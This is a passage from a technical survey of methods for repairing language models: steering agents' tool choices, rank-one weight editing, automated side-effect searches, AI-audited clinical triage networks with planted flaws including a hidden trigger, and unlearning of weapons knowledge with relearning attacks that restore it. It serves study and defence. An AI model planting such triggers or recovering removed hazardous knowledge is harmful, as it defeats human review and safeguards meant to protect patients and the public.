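### What the study supports

The paper shows that Qwen's activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases better than its answers did, and that steering those activations at a single layer corrected only a minority of the misses. Its title says that mechanistic methods "cannot" correct such errors, but the evidence is too limited to support that claim. Basu and colleagues tested two models of about 8 billion weights, one of which performed close to chance, and used an SAE trained on very little text. They didn't try fine-tuning either model, and they say that changing the weights might succeed where steering failed.

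They also suggest using the probe as a monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. A wrong flag would take only a few minutes of a nurse's time. A clinic would first have to test the probe on only real messages, including many more hazards than the 12 real ones in this study.

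## Correcting an agent's choice of tools: when a change counts as a repair

Basu and colleagues scored each hazard as caught or missed, so any change that steering made to a missed hazard's score was a correction. An AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as search engines, databases and booking systems, has more than two options. Before acting, it has to choose whether to call a tool, ask the user for a missing detail, say that it can't help, or answer from its own knowledge. Steering may therefore move it from one wrong choice to another.

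Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built *When2Call*, a test of this choice with 3,652 questions. They started with requests that a known tool call would satisfy and kept 1,295 unchanged. A language model then wrote 1,062 versions with a required detail missing, so the agent should ask for it, and 1,295 related questions that the available tools couldn't answer, so it should say that. All the questions need a tool or outside data, so a direct answer is always wrong.

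### Two options and four

Earlier repairs treated the choice as whether or not to call a tool. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found that six small open models nearly always called a tool when they should, but often called one when they shouldn't. Steering Qwen3.5-9B with SAE features raised its accuracy on questions where it shouldn't call a tool from 37.6% to 54.6%, but lowered its accuracy on questions that needed a call from 96.5% to 91.7%. They also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to ask before acting if details were missing. This raised Ministral-3-8B's accuracy by 45 percentage points on questions where it shouldn't call a tool, but lowered it by 56 points on questions that needed a call.

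In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked on the opposite fault, a small model's tendency to use tools too rarely. They steered the model only when a probe predicted with high confidence whether the request needed a tool. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.18 to 0.50, and its rate of needless calls fell from 15% to 5%.

An agent that chooses among four options can switch from one wrong choice to another, which can't happen when there are only two options and one is right. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, illustrate this with an agent that can search for flights. In each of three conversations, steering changes its decision from calling the search tool to asking the user for information. If the user forgot to name a departure city, the change is a repair. If the user wants a flight's current status, which the tool can't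 provide, the agent should say so, and asking for the flight number replaces one mistake with another. If the request was complete, steering has replaced a correct search with a needless question. The number of correct decisions rises by one in the first case, stays the same in the second and falls by one in the third.

### How SAKIKO works

In their SAKIKO procedure, Li and Li first group a model's errors on training questions by the action it should have taken and the action it took. One common type is calling a tool when the model should have said that it couldn't help. For each type with enough examples, they train a probe to recognise the error from the activations at the end of the prompt. When the probe fires on a new request, the model processes the request again with a steering direction added at an earlier layer. Otherwise, the original decision stands.

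In the later experiments, the direction comes from the gradient, which Guo and colleagues also found to be a better guide than association. This direction is the average one in which a small push raises the score of the right action relative to the wrong one.

Li and Li then check where every steered decision lands. For one type of error, let *N* be the number of errors, *A* the number that steering moves to the right action and *O* the number it moves to another wrong action. The rest stay as they were. Let *C* be the number of decisions that were correct before steering, *T* the number of those that the probe fired on, and *B* the number that steering broke. The main measures are:

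target-hit rate = A / (A + O)

target gain = (A − O) / N

damage over all correct decisions = B / C

damage over touched decisions = B / T

The target-hit rate is the share of changed errors that reached the right action. Net gain, the usual measure, is the number of errors corrected minus *B*. It leaves out *O*, and corrections can cancel out breakages.

In the last step, Li and Li accept a claim of repair only if the results meet conditions they set before opening the test data.

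### A net gain of 55 with 52 correct decisions broken

In an early experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the probes fired on 200 errors and 93 correct decisions. Steering changed 153 of the errors, 107 to the right action and 46 to another wrong one, for a target-hit rate of 0.70. It also turned 52 of the correct decisions into errors. The net gain of 55 correct decisions raised accuracy on the 548 test questions by ten percentage points.

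Steering broke 56% of the correct decisions it was applied to (20% of all 264 correct decisions) and corrected 54% of the errors it was applied to. Because these two rates are about equal, the gain came almost entirely from the probes, which fired on about twice as many errors as correct decisions.

It also depended on Phi being wrong on more than half of the test questions. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and steering corrects the same share of its errors and breaks the same share of its correct decisions as it did for Phi. In 1,000 decisions, steering would correct about 38 errors and break about 177 correct decisions. It would break even for an agent that is right about two thirds of the time. Many developers would want to repair agents that are already more accurate than that, and this change would make those agents worse.

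Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Among decisions on which the probe was at least 90% confident, Li and Li found that steering still broke more than half of the correct ones. Net gain was also a poor guide to the damage. Over five runs with somewhat different settings, it stayed between 53 and 67, while the number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52.

### One repair admitted, two declined

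Li and Li wrote the gate after these early experiments and applied it to three other models. In each, they tried to correct a single type of error, calling a tool when the agent should have said that it couldn't help. The gate has ten conditions, and a repair must meet all of them:

- Three check the experiment itself. The test set must contain at least 30 errors of this type, a push of zero strength must leave every decision unchanged, and the run must finish without technical failures.
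- One requires the steering direction to beat 59 random directions of the same strength.
- Four concern where the decisions land. The target gain must be above 0 and the target-hit rate above 0.5, and so must the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals.
- Two concern damage. The share of all correct decisions that steering breaks must be at most 5%, and so must the upper limit on that share.

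In Mistral-7B, one of the early models, the chosen direction had a net gain of 12, less than the average of 29 for random directions.

The four conditions on destination are in effect a single test of whether *A* reliably exceeds *O*. Target gain is positive exactly when *A* is larger than *O*, which is also when the target-hit rate is above 0.5. Li and Li accept this for the measured values but say the two interval conditions are not equivalent. Yet they compute the intervals by resampling the errors, and the same algebra holds in every resample, so the interval conditions should also pass or fail together.

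| Model | Errors moved to the right action | Errors moved to another wrong action | Correct decisions touched | Correct decisions broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 107 | 46 | 93 | 52 | predates the gate |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 14 | 6 | 0 | admitted |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 27 | 50 | 1 | declined |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 10 | 11 | 1 | declined |

Only Qwen3-8B passed, with a target-hit rate of 0.73 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.85). Qwen3-4B had a rate of 0.58, but its interval ran from 0.46 to 0.70, so more than half of its changed errors may be going to another wrong action. Gemma had a rate of 0.63, with a lower limit of 0.44. Across corrected errors of every type, the two Qwen models had net gains of 40 and 39, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have treated them alike.

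A declined repair may still work, because the test may have had too few changed errors to show that it does. Li and Li calculate that if the true target-hit rate is 0.58, a test would need about 245 changed errors to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 0.5. Qwen3-4B had 64. If the true rate is 0.73, about 30 would be enough.

The table also separates the two senses of precision. Qwen3-4B's probe fired on 118 errors and 50 correct decisions, and Phi's fired on a similar mix of 200 errors and 93 correct decisions. But steering broke only one of Qwen's 50 correct decisions, compared with 52 of Phi's 93. Most of the extra damage in Phi must therefore have come from its steering rather than from worse detection. Phi's steering used different directions and covered three types of error.

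Li and Li also compared steering in Qwen3-8B with a simpler method that leaves the activations unchanged and shifts the model's final scores for the possible actions by a fixed amount. The simpler method had a net gain of 39, against 40 for steering. In the 58 errors it changed, the model switched to the right action 37 times and to another wrong one 21 times, a target-hit rate of 0.64, against 0.73 for steering. This difference could easily be chance, and on Qwen3-4B the simpler method had the higher target gain, so the experiments don't show that either method is better.

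The target-hit rate also counts every wrong destination as equally bad. An agent that asks a needless question wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but one that invents an answer may mislead them. If most of the 21 were needless questions, a developer might not mind them much.

### No damage in six decisions

Qwen3-8B met the damage conditions because steering broke none of its 211 correct decisions. But the probe fired on only six of them, and the procedure leaves the other 205 unchanged by design. The result is less reassuring when judged on those six decisions than on all 211.

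Suppose steering breaks a share *p* of a group of decisions. The chance that *n* independent decisions from the group all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For *n* = 211 this gives 1.4%, and for *n* = 6 it gives 39%. There is a shortcut for large *n*. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

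p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand proposed in 1983, according to *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020). For 211 decisions it also gives 1.4%, but for six it gives 50%, which is too high. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule for samples of more than 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had reported a series of operations with no deaths or complications.

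The 1.4% limit applies to a correct decision picked at random, which the probe will usually leave alone. The 39% limit applies to a correct decision that the model makes under steering. There is a similar distinction in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can be applied to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If a trial has thousands of patients but only six are over 80, it shows little about the drug's risks for that age group.

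A developer needs the limit for touched decisions because the probe may fire more often in use than in the test, where it fired on 3% of Qwen3-8B's correct decisions. If users worded their requests differently and it fired on 20%, steering could break up to 8% of all correct decisions without contradicting the test result.

When Li and Li removed the probe and steered every tool call, steering broke 29 of Qwen3-8B's 176 correct calls, or 16.5%. At that rate, steering six correct decisions would leave all of them correct about a third of the time. The six may be more fragile than an average tool call, since the probe mistook them for errors.

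The gate could not have caught this because it set its upper limit by resampling the observed decisions. Resampling a set with no breakages never produces one, so the limit was zero, however few decisions steering had touched. Li and Li point this out and also report the exact limits. By those limits, the declined Qwen3-4B has much better evidence of safety on touched decisions than the admitted Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-4B had one breakage in 50, which gives a limit of 9%.

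To bring the limit for touched decisions below 5%, a test needs at least 59 of them with no breakages, or 93 with one. None of the three models has close to that many, so a gate that used this measure would have declined all three. At six touched decisions per 548 questions, Qwen3-8B would need about 5,400 questions, more than When2Call contains. It would take less work to run the probe on a large collection of ordinary requests and have people check only the ones it fires on.

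### What the licence covers

Li and Li call an admission a licence, and this one covers only one type of error in Qwen3-8B, with one steering direction at one strength. Steering corrected 38 of the 87 errors of that type, so more than half remained. None of the ten conditions tests for a loss of general capability. The correct answers come from an automated process, and Li and Li did not relabel them. Ross and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers were sound.

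The licence also covers only the kind of action the agent chooses. An agent that rightly decides to search for flights can still search for the wrong date, and in a long task a good decision at one step may not improve the final result. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes a way to measure whether an intervention improves that result. At each point where an intervention is possible, a program randomly applies or withholds it, then lets the agent continue. Comparing how the tasks end shows whether intervening helped, and requires no access to the model's activations.

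Retraining may be a better repair for this fault than steering, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test by about seven percentage points. Ross and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on questions like those in When2Call, and its accuracy rose from 48% to 68%. However, its accuracy at making correct tool calls on another benchmark fell from 58% to 52%. They then tried preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response to each question. This raised an 8-billion-weight model's accuracy from 49% to 70% and kept its tool-calling accuracy at about 62%. The gains from retraining were about three times as large as the gain from steering, though they are probably inflated because the training questions came from the same process as the test questions.

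## Editing facts and rules in a model's weights

Fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, and steering has to run each time somebody uses it. Researchers developed model editing to avoid both problems. They work out which few weights to change, change them once and leave the rest alone. The mathematics dates to 1972, when Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described how a single matrix can store many associations. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues used the idea to alter networks that generate images. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied it to facts in language models and named the method ROME, for rank-one model editing. Researchers still test ROME.

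### How causal tracing looks for a fact

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find which activations matter for that answer, causal tracing runs the model three times:

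1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence as usual and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's input for "Space Needle", so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back the saved activations for one token at one layer. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much those activations matter.

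Meng and colleagues repeated the third run for every token and layer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, over ten neighbouring layers, raised it by up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs raised it by up to 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

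### The edit as a least-squares problem

An MLP ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix *W*. ROME treats the list going in as a key *k*, which identifies the subject, and the list coming out as a value *v*, which holds facts about it. Let the columns of *K* be the keys the layer already handles and the columns of *V* their values. ROME assumes that *W* is the best fit to them, meaning that it minimises ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

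WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Suppose a researcher wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. To get the new key k\*, they run the model on 50 short random openings followed by "Space Needle" and average the keys at the last token. To get the new value v\*, they search for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while meeting one constraint exactly, Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint with a list of multipliers Λ and look for the point where the derivative of this expression is zero:

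½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk\* − v\*)

Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix, and writing *C* for KKᵀ, leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this into the constraint fixes the multipliers:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Nobody has the full list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from Wikipedia text. The change to the matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify which layer of a model has been edited.

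The formula also shows how an edit affects other subjects. For any other key *k*, it changes the layer's output by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle. Suppose *C* is the identity matrix, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and another Seattle landmark's key is (0.6, 0.8). The fraction for the landmark is 0.6, so it gets 60% of the push towards Paris. Least squares keeps this leakage small on average over the sampled keys but doesn't remove it.

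In the original tests, the leakage looked minor. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%.

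The edited models generated false supporting details. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's landmarks. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a way to study how models store facts, not as a practical way to correct them at scale.

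### Locating a fact did not show where to edit it

If ROME works because tracing finds the right place, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact being edited. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

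They also measured how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The first figure probably exaggerates how much the choice matters. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so much of the variation must come from that one bad layer. Tracing also had little variation left to explain, because success was so close to its ceiling elsewhere. But tracing also added little when they measured success on reworded prompts and similar subjects, and when they tested three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. It never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

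Tracing may still be right about where a model carries a fact. It measures which activations carry the information while the model runs, and a change at another layer may be able to override them. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Tracing did give useful guidance about which token to edit, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name than at others. But an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little of the fact, which undermines the common argument that if editing a component changes a behaviour, the behaviour must have been located there.

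The experiments covered simple facts in two models of up to 6 billion weights and compared whole layers rather than smaller parts. Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, tests ROME on moral judgements using a software library's default layer for the edits.

### When the edited model has to write its own answer

ROME and competing methods did much worse in later tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that models had actually answered wrong. Under the usual scoring, the edits succeeded about 96% of the time on average. When the edited Llama-2-7B answered the questions normally, the average was 38.5%.

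The usual scoring inflated the edited models' results in two ways. First, it used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct words so far before checking the next one. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that starts with the wrong first name is still given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it predicts the surname. Second, it cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which hid whatever came next. One edited model gave Röntgen's name correctly and then kept repeating it. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, began with the desired "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In a controlled test of ROME on Llama-3-8B, removing teacher forcing lowered its success from 93.0% to 85.1%. Letting the answers run to their natural end lowered it more, from 78.3% to 55.6%, as judged by a language model.

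The table compares Llama-2-7B after one edit and after 1,000 edits in a row. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts, and MEND uses a trained network to predict the weight changes. WISE and GRACE store new facts in added memory modules.

| Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, normal answers | 1,000 edits, normal answers | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
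| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

After 1,000 edits, ROME had destroyed nearly everything the test measured, including its own corrections. GRACE left unrelated answers intact but hardly ever produced the right new one. The derivation suggests that repeated ROME edits fail because each edit is constrained only to fit the newest fact, so nothing preserves the earlier corrections and the leakage adds up. Yang and colleagues also applied MEMIT in five batches of 20 edits, and the first batch's success rate fell sharply as they added the later ones. They didn't test the easiest alternative, putting the correct fact in the prompt, which they acknowledge might work better.

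### Searching for side effects that nobody predicted

Testing a model on unrelated facts can reveal only damage to facts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for other changes without deciding in advance what they might be.

They give the original and the changed model the same prompts, grouped by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model, the discriminator, then receives the hypothesis and unlabelled responses to new prompts, and scores how well each response fits the description of one model or the other. A hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after the same Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% that Basu and colleagues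 used for their SAE features. Another language model then summarises the hypotheses that passed. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents.

To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the persona correctly, even though the prompts were about other traits. They then examined three real changes, using prompts about personality and values, prompts about named subjects such as people, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed.

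| Change to the model | Personality and values (of 135) | Named subjects (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The ten ROME edits were supposed to change ten facts. The new answer in one of them was Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about something else. It presented entertainers as political figures. It also tended to turn conversations into questionnaires, and it justified harm or deception more often. A conventional test that measures only whether the model's next word is "Yes" or "No" had shown almost no change.

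The drift towards Albania is fairly convincing because it matches the content of the edits. The evidence on harm is weaker. Only about two of the 41 hypotheses on personality and values could be false discoveries, but each hypothesis tends to bundle several differences. One that mentions both digressions and a willingness to deceive could pass because of the digressions alone. The discriminator's average AUROC on these hypotheses was only 0.63, and Pope and colleagues did not test the summarised themes separately. They also examined only one set of ten edits. The result is a reason for developers to test the edited model's attitude to harm directly.

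The other two changes also had side effects. Training on reasoning made the model work step by step, as intended, but it also made the model reject harmful ideas more consistently and present itself as an AI under human supervision. The model made to forget Harry Potter left more answers incomplete and more often gave people the wrong roles, though the difference was small. No hypothesis about its personality or values passed, which suggests that the method doesn't readily report differences that aren't there. The method can still miss rare failures because it compares typical responses.

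### Precise repairs in very small networks

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, November 2026) reported far more precise edits. Its networks decide whether a request for head-and-neck radiotherapy can go to automated planning or must go to a physicist and a physician. Each network reads eight numbers, such as dose limits and volumes, and should escalate the request if any of four written rules applies. Most of the networks had just 433 adjustable numbers, including their weights.

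The researchers planted one flaw in each of 18 networks through the training data. In 12, the training data included one rule only in cases where another also applied, so the network never learned to apply the first rule alone. Three used a spinal cord dose threshold that was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The last three had a hidden trigger that made the network send requests to automated planning instead of escalating them when the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the raw weights, with no test data and no way to run code. It had to identify the flaw and fix it by changing as few weights as possible.

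It identified the broken rule in 16 networks, and its edits removed all 16 flaws. The researchers checked each repair on about 420,000 requests and compared it with two alternatives.

| Repair | Flaws removed | Correct decisions broken in each network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's edits after a correct diagnosis | 16 of 16 | None in 14 networks; 2 and 18 in the others |
| A script told which rule was broken | 18 of 18 | None in 12 networks; up to 5,074 in the other six |
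| Fine-tuning on 200,000 labelled requests | 18 of 18 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

The script always had the right diagnosis, but it damaged a third of the networks because it added a detector for the missing rule without checking what else the detector affected. Fine-tuning also worked well and removed the triggers that Claude had missed, but it changed nearly every weight. Claude changed a median of three weights, few enough for a physicist to check by hand.

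For the 14 clean repairs, the rule of three puts the rate of broken decisions below about 7 per million for requests like those in the test. That is much stronger evidence than the six touched decisions behind Li and Li's licence. Nusrat and Nusrat then searched about 20 million more requests for each repair and found broken decisions in four of the 16 repairs, at rates of at most 38 per million.

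### Missed flaws and an edit to a healthy network

Claude missed two of the three triggers. For one, it declared the network sound. For the other, it reported a fault in the wrong rule, and its edit left the trigger in place and broke 1,181 correct decisions, all on requests that should have gone to a person. In four trial networks, Claude also missed a flaw that the researchers had introduced by accident. The flaw let through about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure.

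Claude had more trouble with healthy networks than with broken ones. Of five healthy networks, it judged two to be healthy without having to be told to answer, judged a third healthy only tentatively, and never reached a verdict on the fourth. In the fifth, it reported a fault that didn't exist and changed two weights to correct it, which broke 2,018 decisions. Claude made both this harmful edit and the one to the trigger network after it had used up its reasoning allowance and the researchers had told it to answer. It had marked both answers as unfinished.

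The auditor's precision depends heavily on how common flaws are, though one false alarm among five healthy networks allows only a rough estimate. If 5 of every 100 networks were flawed, an auditor with this record would correctly diagnose between four and five of them and raise about 19 false alarms, a precision of about 19%. Applying every proposed edit would then do a lot of damage. A gate that checked networks against the written rules would have caught both harmful edits, and it would take little time, since checking all 21 networks in the main experiment took 0.4 seconds.

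The gate also has to run the network the same way the hospital will. Several of Claude's repairs used weights of 100,000 or more, which are too large for the 16-bit arithmetic that many systems use to save time. In 16-bit arithmetic, two of the three repairs to the rule about the jawbone sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a person.

Claude contributed the repair, but its reading of the weights found nothing that simpler methods would have missed. Testing the networks against the rules exposed all 18 flaws, and simple statistics on the weights picked out the same 15 that didn't involve a trigger, although the researchers chose the statistics knowing what kinds of flaw to expect.

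### Why Keel judges an edit by the failure it removes

Most language models have no written rules to check against, so an editor needs another way to tell whether a repair is working. *Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) found overall accuracy too noisy for this. The paper aimed to repair two small Qwen3.5 models that answer questions about images but often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens, without ever answering. The editor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could inspect and rewrite the weights and run a limited number of tests, but it could not train the models.

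A good edit might raise accuracy by three percentage points. On a test of a few hundred questions, the standard error is also about three points, so the editor can't tell that gain from luck. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Edits can change the share of answers that end in a loop by much more. In the smaller model, one edit reduced that share from 37.8% to 5.9%. The same editor ran 31 comparisons between edited and original weights. Loops fell by more than two standard errors in 18 of them, while accuracy rose by that much in only one. Editors that had no diagnosis and were told only to raise accuracy mostly ended up making no edit.

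Keel starts by running the unedited model on 512 practice questions to find out how it fails. It then gives several editors, working independently, the task of reducing the share of answers cut off at the token limit without significantly lowering accuracy. A separate program tests their edits on 1,000 questions the editors haven't seen. An edit passes if it reduces the share of cut-off answers by more than two standard errors and raises accuracy. The program keeps the passing edit with the highest accuracy.

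The accuracy condition matters because an edit can reduce a diagnosed failure much more than it improves the answers. In the smaller model, loops fell by 32 points, but cut-off answers fell only from 48.3% to 39.8% and accuracy rose only from 36.0% to 39.1%. Most of the answers that still hit the limit no longer repeated themselves but were too long. The condition is still a weak safeguard, because an edit with no real effect on accuracy would pass about half the time, and some slightly harmful edits would pass too.

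On the larger model, the edit that Fan and colleagues kept combined the work of two editors that were given the diagnosis but not told to judge their edits by it, so the diagnosis may matter more than the stated goal. The two editors changed different parts of the network. One reversed a direction in the outputs of four attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), while the other strengthened a single head in a later layer by half. Both edits reduced the loops, which fits the earlier evidence that a model often has several places where an edit will work. The editors found these places by trying edits and measuring the results.

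Fan and colleagues combined the edit with a rule that forces an answer near the token limit, which raised the larger model's average accuracy on six image benchmarks from 65.2% to 72.3%. The rule alone, which doesn't change the weights, raised it to 71.3%. These image benchmarks wouldn't show whether the edit had changed other behavior, such as which requests the model refuses.

### From 433 weights to billions

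Even in the clinical networks, the checking wasn't exhaustive, because the inputs are continuous and the 420,000 requests were only a sample of them. For networks this small, formal verification can prove that a network follows its rules or find a case where it doesn't. Nusrat and Nusrat didn't try it, but they expect it would do better than Claude at this size. The computation it requires grows quickly as networks get larger, and the rules must be written as code, which nobody has done for what a chatbot should say.

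Reading the weights directly also becomes impractical for large models. Printing a network takes about ten characters per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights would take about 80 billion characters. Claude repaired networks with 4,801 weights as easily as the smallest ones, but those had only one kind of flaw. In an earlier experiment that Nusrat and Nusrat describe, GPT-6 Astra was given two copies of a language model with only 270 million weights and couldn't tell from the weights which copy had learned to agree with its user.

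A small edit is also more likely to affect other behavior in a large model. In the trial networks, Claude built the missing rule almost entirely from units that had been active on fewer than 3% of requests, so the edit had little to disturb. A ROME edit, by contrast, changes a matrix that the model uses for every token it reads.

The remaining option is sampling, which works at any size but gives weaker assurance for a language model. There are about 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the sample has to come from what people usually ask, and it reveals little about rare or hostile requests. If reviewers check 3,000 typical answers from an edited model and find none that the edit has spoiled, the rate of spoiled answers could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require checking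 3 million answers, too many for people to read. An automatic judge could grade them, but its false alarms would probably far outnumber faults that rare.

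## Removing hazardous knowledge from a model

Unlearning tries to remove a whole body of knowledge from a finished model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, whereas model editing replaces individual facts. A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals or a classifier, but it can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. The removal has to be precise, because the hazardous knowledge can return if too little is removed, and removing too much also takes away harmless knowledge close to it, such as the virology a medical student needs.

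### How representation misdirection works

Much of the research builds on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both a test and a method. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The questions cover subjects close to the dangerous ones, because experts removed anything truly sensitive. The method became known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).

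RMU fine-tunes a model on two kinds of text: hazardous text, such as the biology papers behind the test questions, and ordinary Wikipedia articles. Let *a* be the original model's activations at one chosen layer and *a′* the activations of the model being changed. Before training, the developer picks a random direction *u* of length 1 and a large number *c*. *LLM Unlearning* gives the complete loss, which training makes as small as possible:

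loss = ‖a′(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖a′(ordinary text) − a(ordinary text)‖²

The first term, the forget loss, pushes the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. The second, the retain loss, keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and α sets its weight. Suppose a layer has only two activations, a hazardous text produces (3, 4), and the target *c·u* is (20, 0). The forget loss starts at 17² + 4², or 305. The retain loss starts at zero because nothing has changed yet, and it rises only when reducing the forget loss changes the activations for ordinary text. As the hazardous activations move towards the target, later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training, and the model tends to write gibberish about the hazardous subject.

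The first version, called CUT, used directions that ran from "expert" to "novice" in the subject instead of a random direction. It lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The best of three older methods left the biology score at 45.2% and lowered the MMLU score by almost five points.

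The MMLU average obscured some of the damage because the test covers 57 subjects, and losing 25 points in one lowers the average by less than half a point. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method "unlearns too much". They had collected harmless biology papers to use in the retain loss, but the method worked better without them, because training on similar material tended to restore the knowledge the method was removing. With Wikipedia articles alone, the data did not distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also attributes the damage to the forget loss, which disturbs all of a hazardous text's features, including those that harmless texts share.

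### Knowledge that comes back

Li and colleagues checked whether the knowledge was still in the model. Probes on the activations did only slightly better than guessing, and an automated jailbreak failed on the two questions they tried. But neither check changed the model's weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, and found that nearly all of the performance on the biology questions returned after 200 steps of further training. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods, and notes that fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also undo unlearning by accident.

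If removed knowledge returns after further training, the model might have learned it again from the training data. To rule that out, researchers can test the model on removed facts that were not in that data. If the model recalls those facts too, its weights must still have held them.

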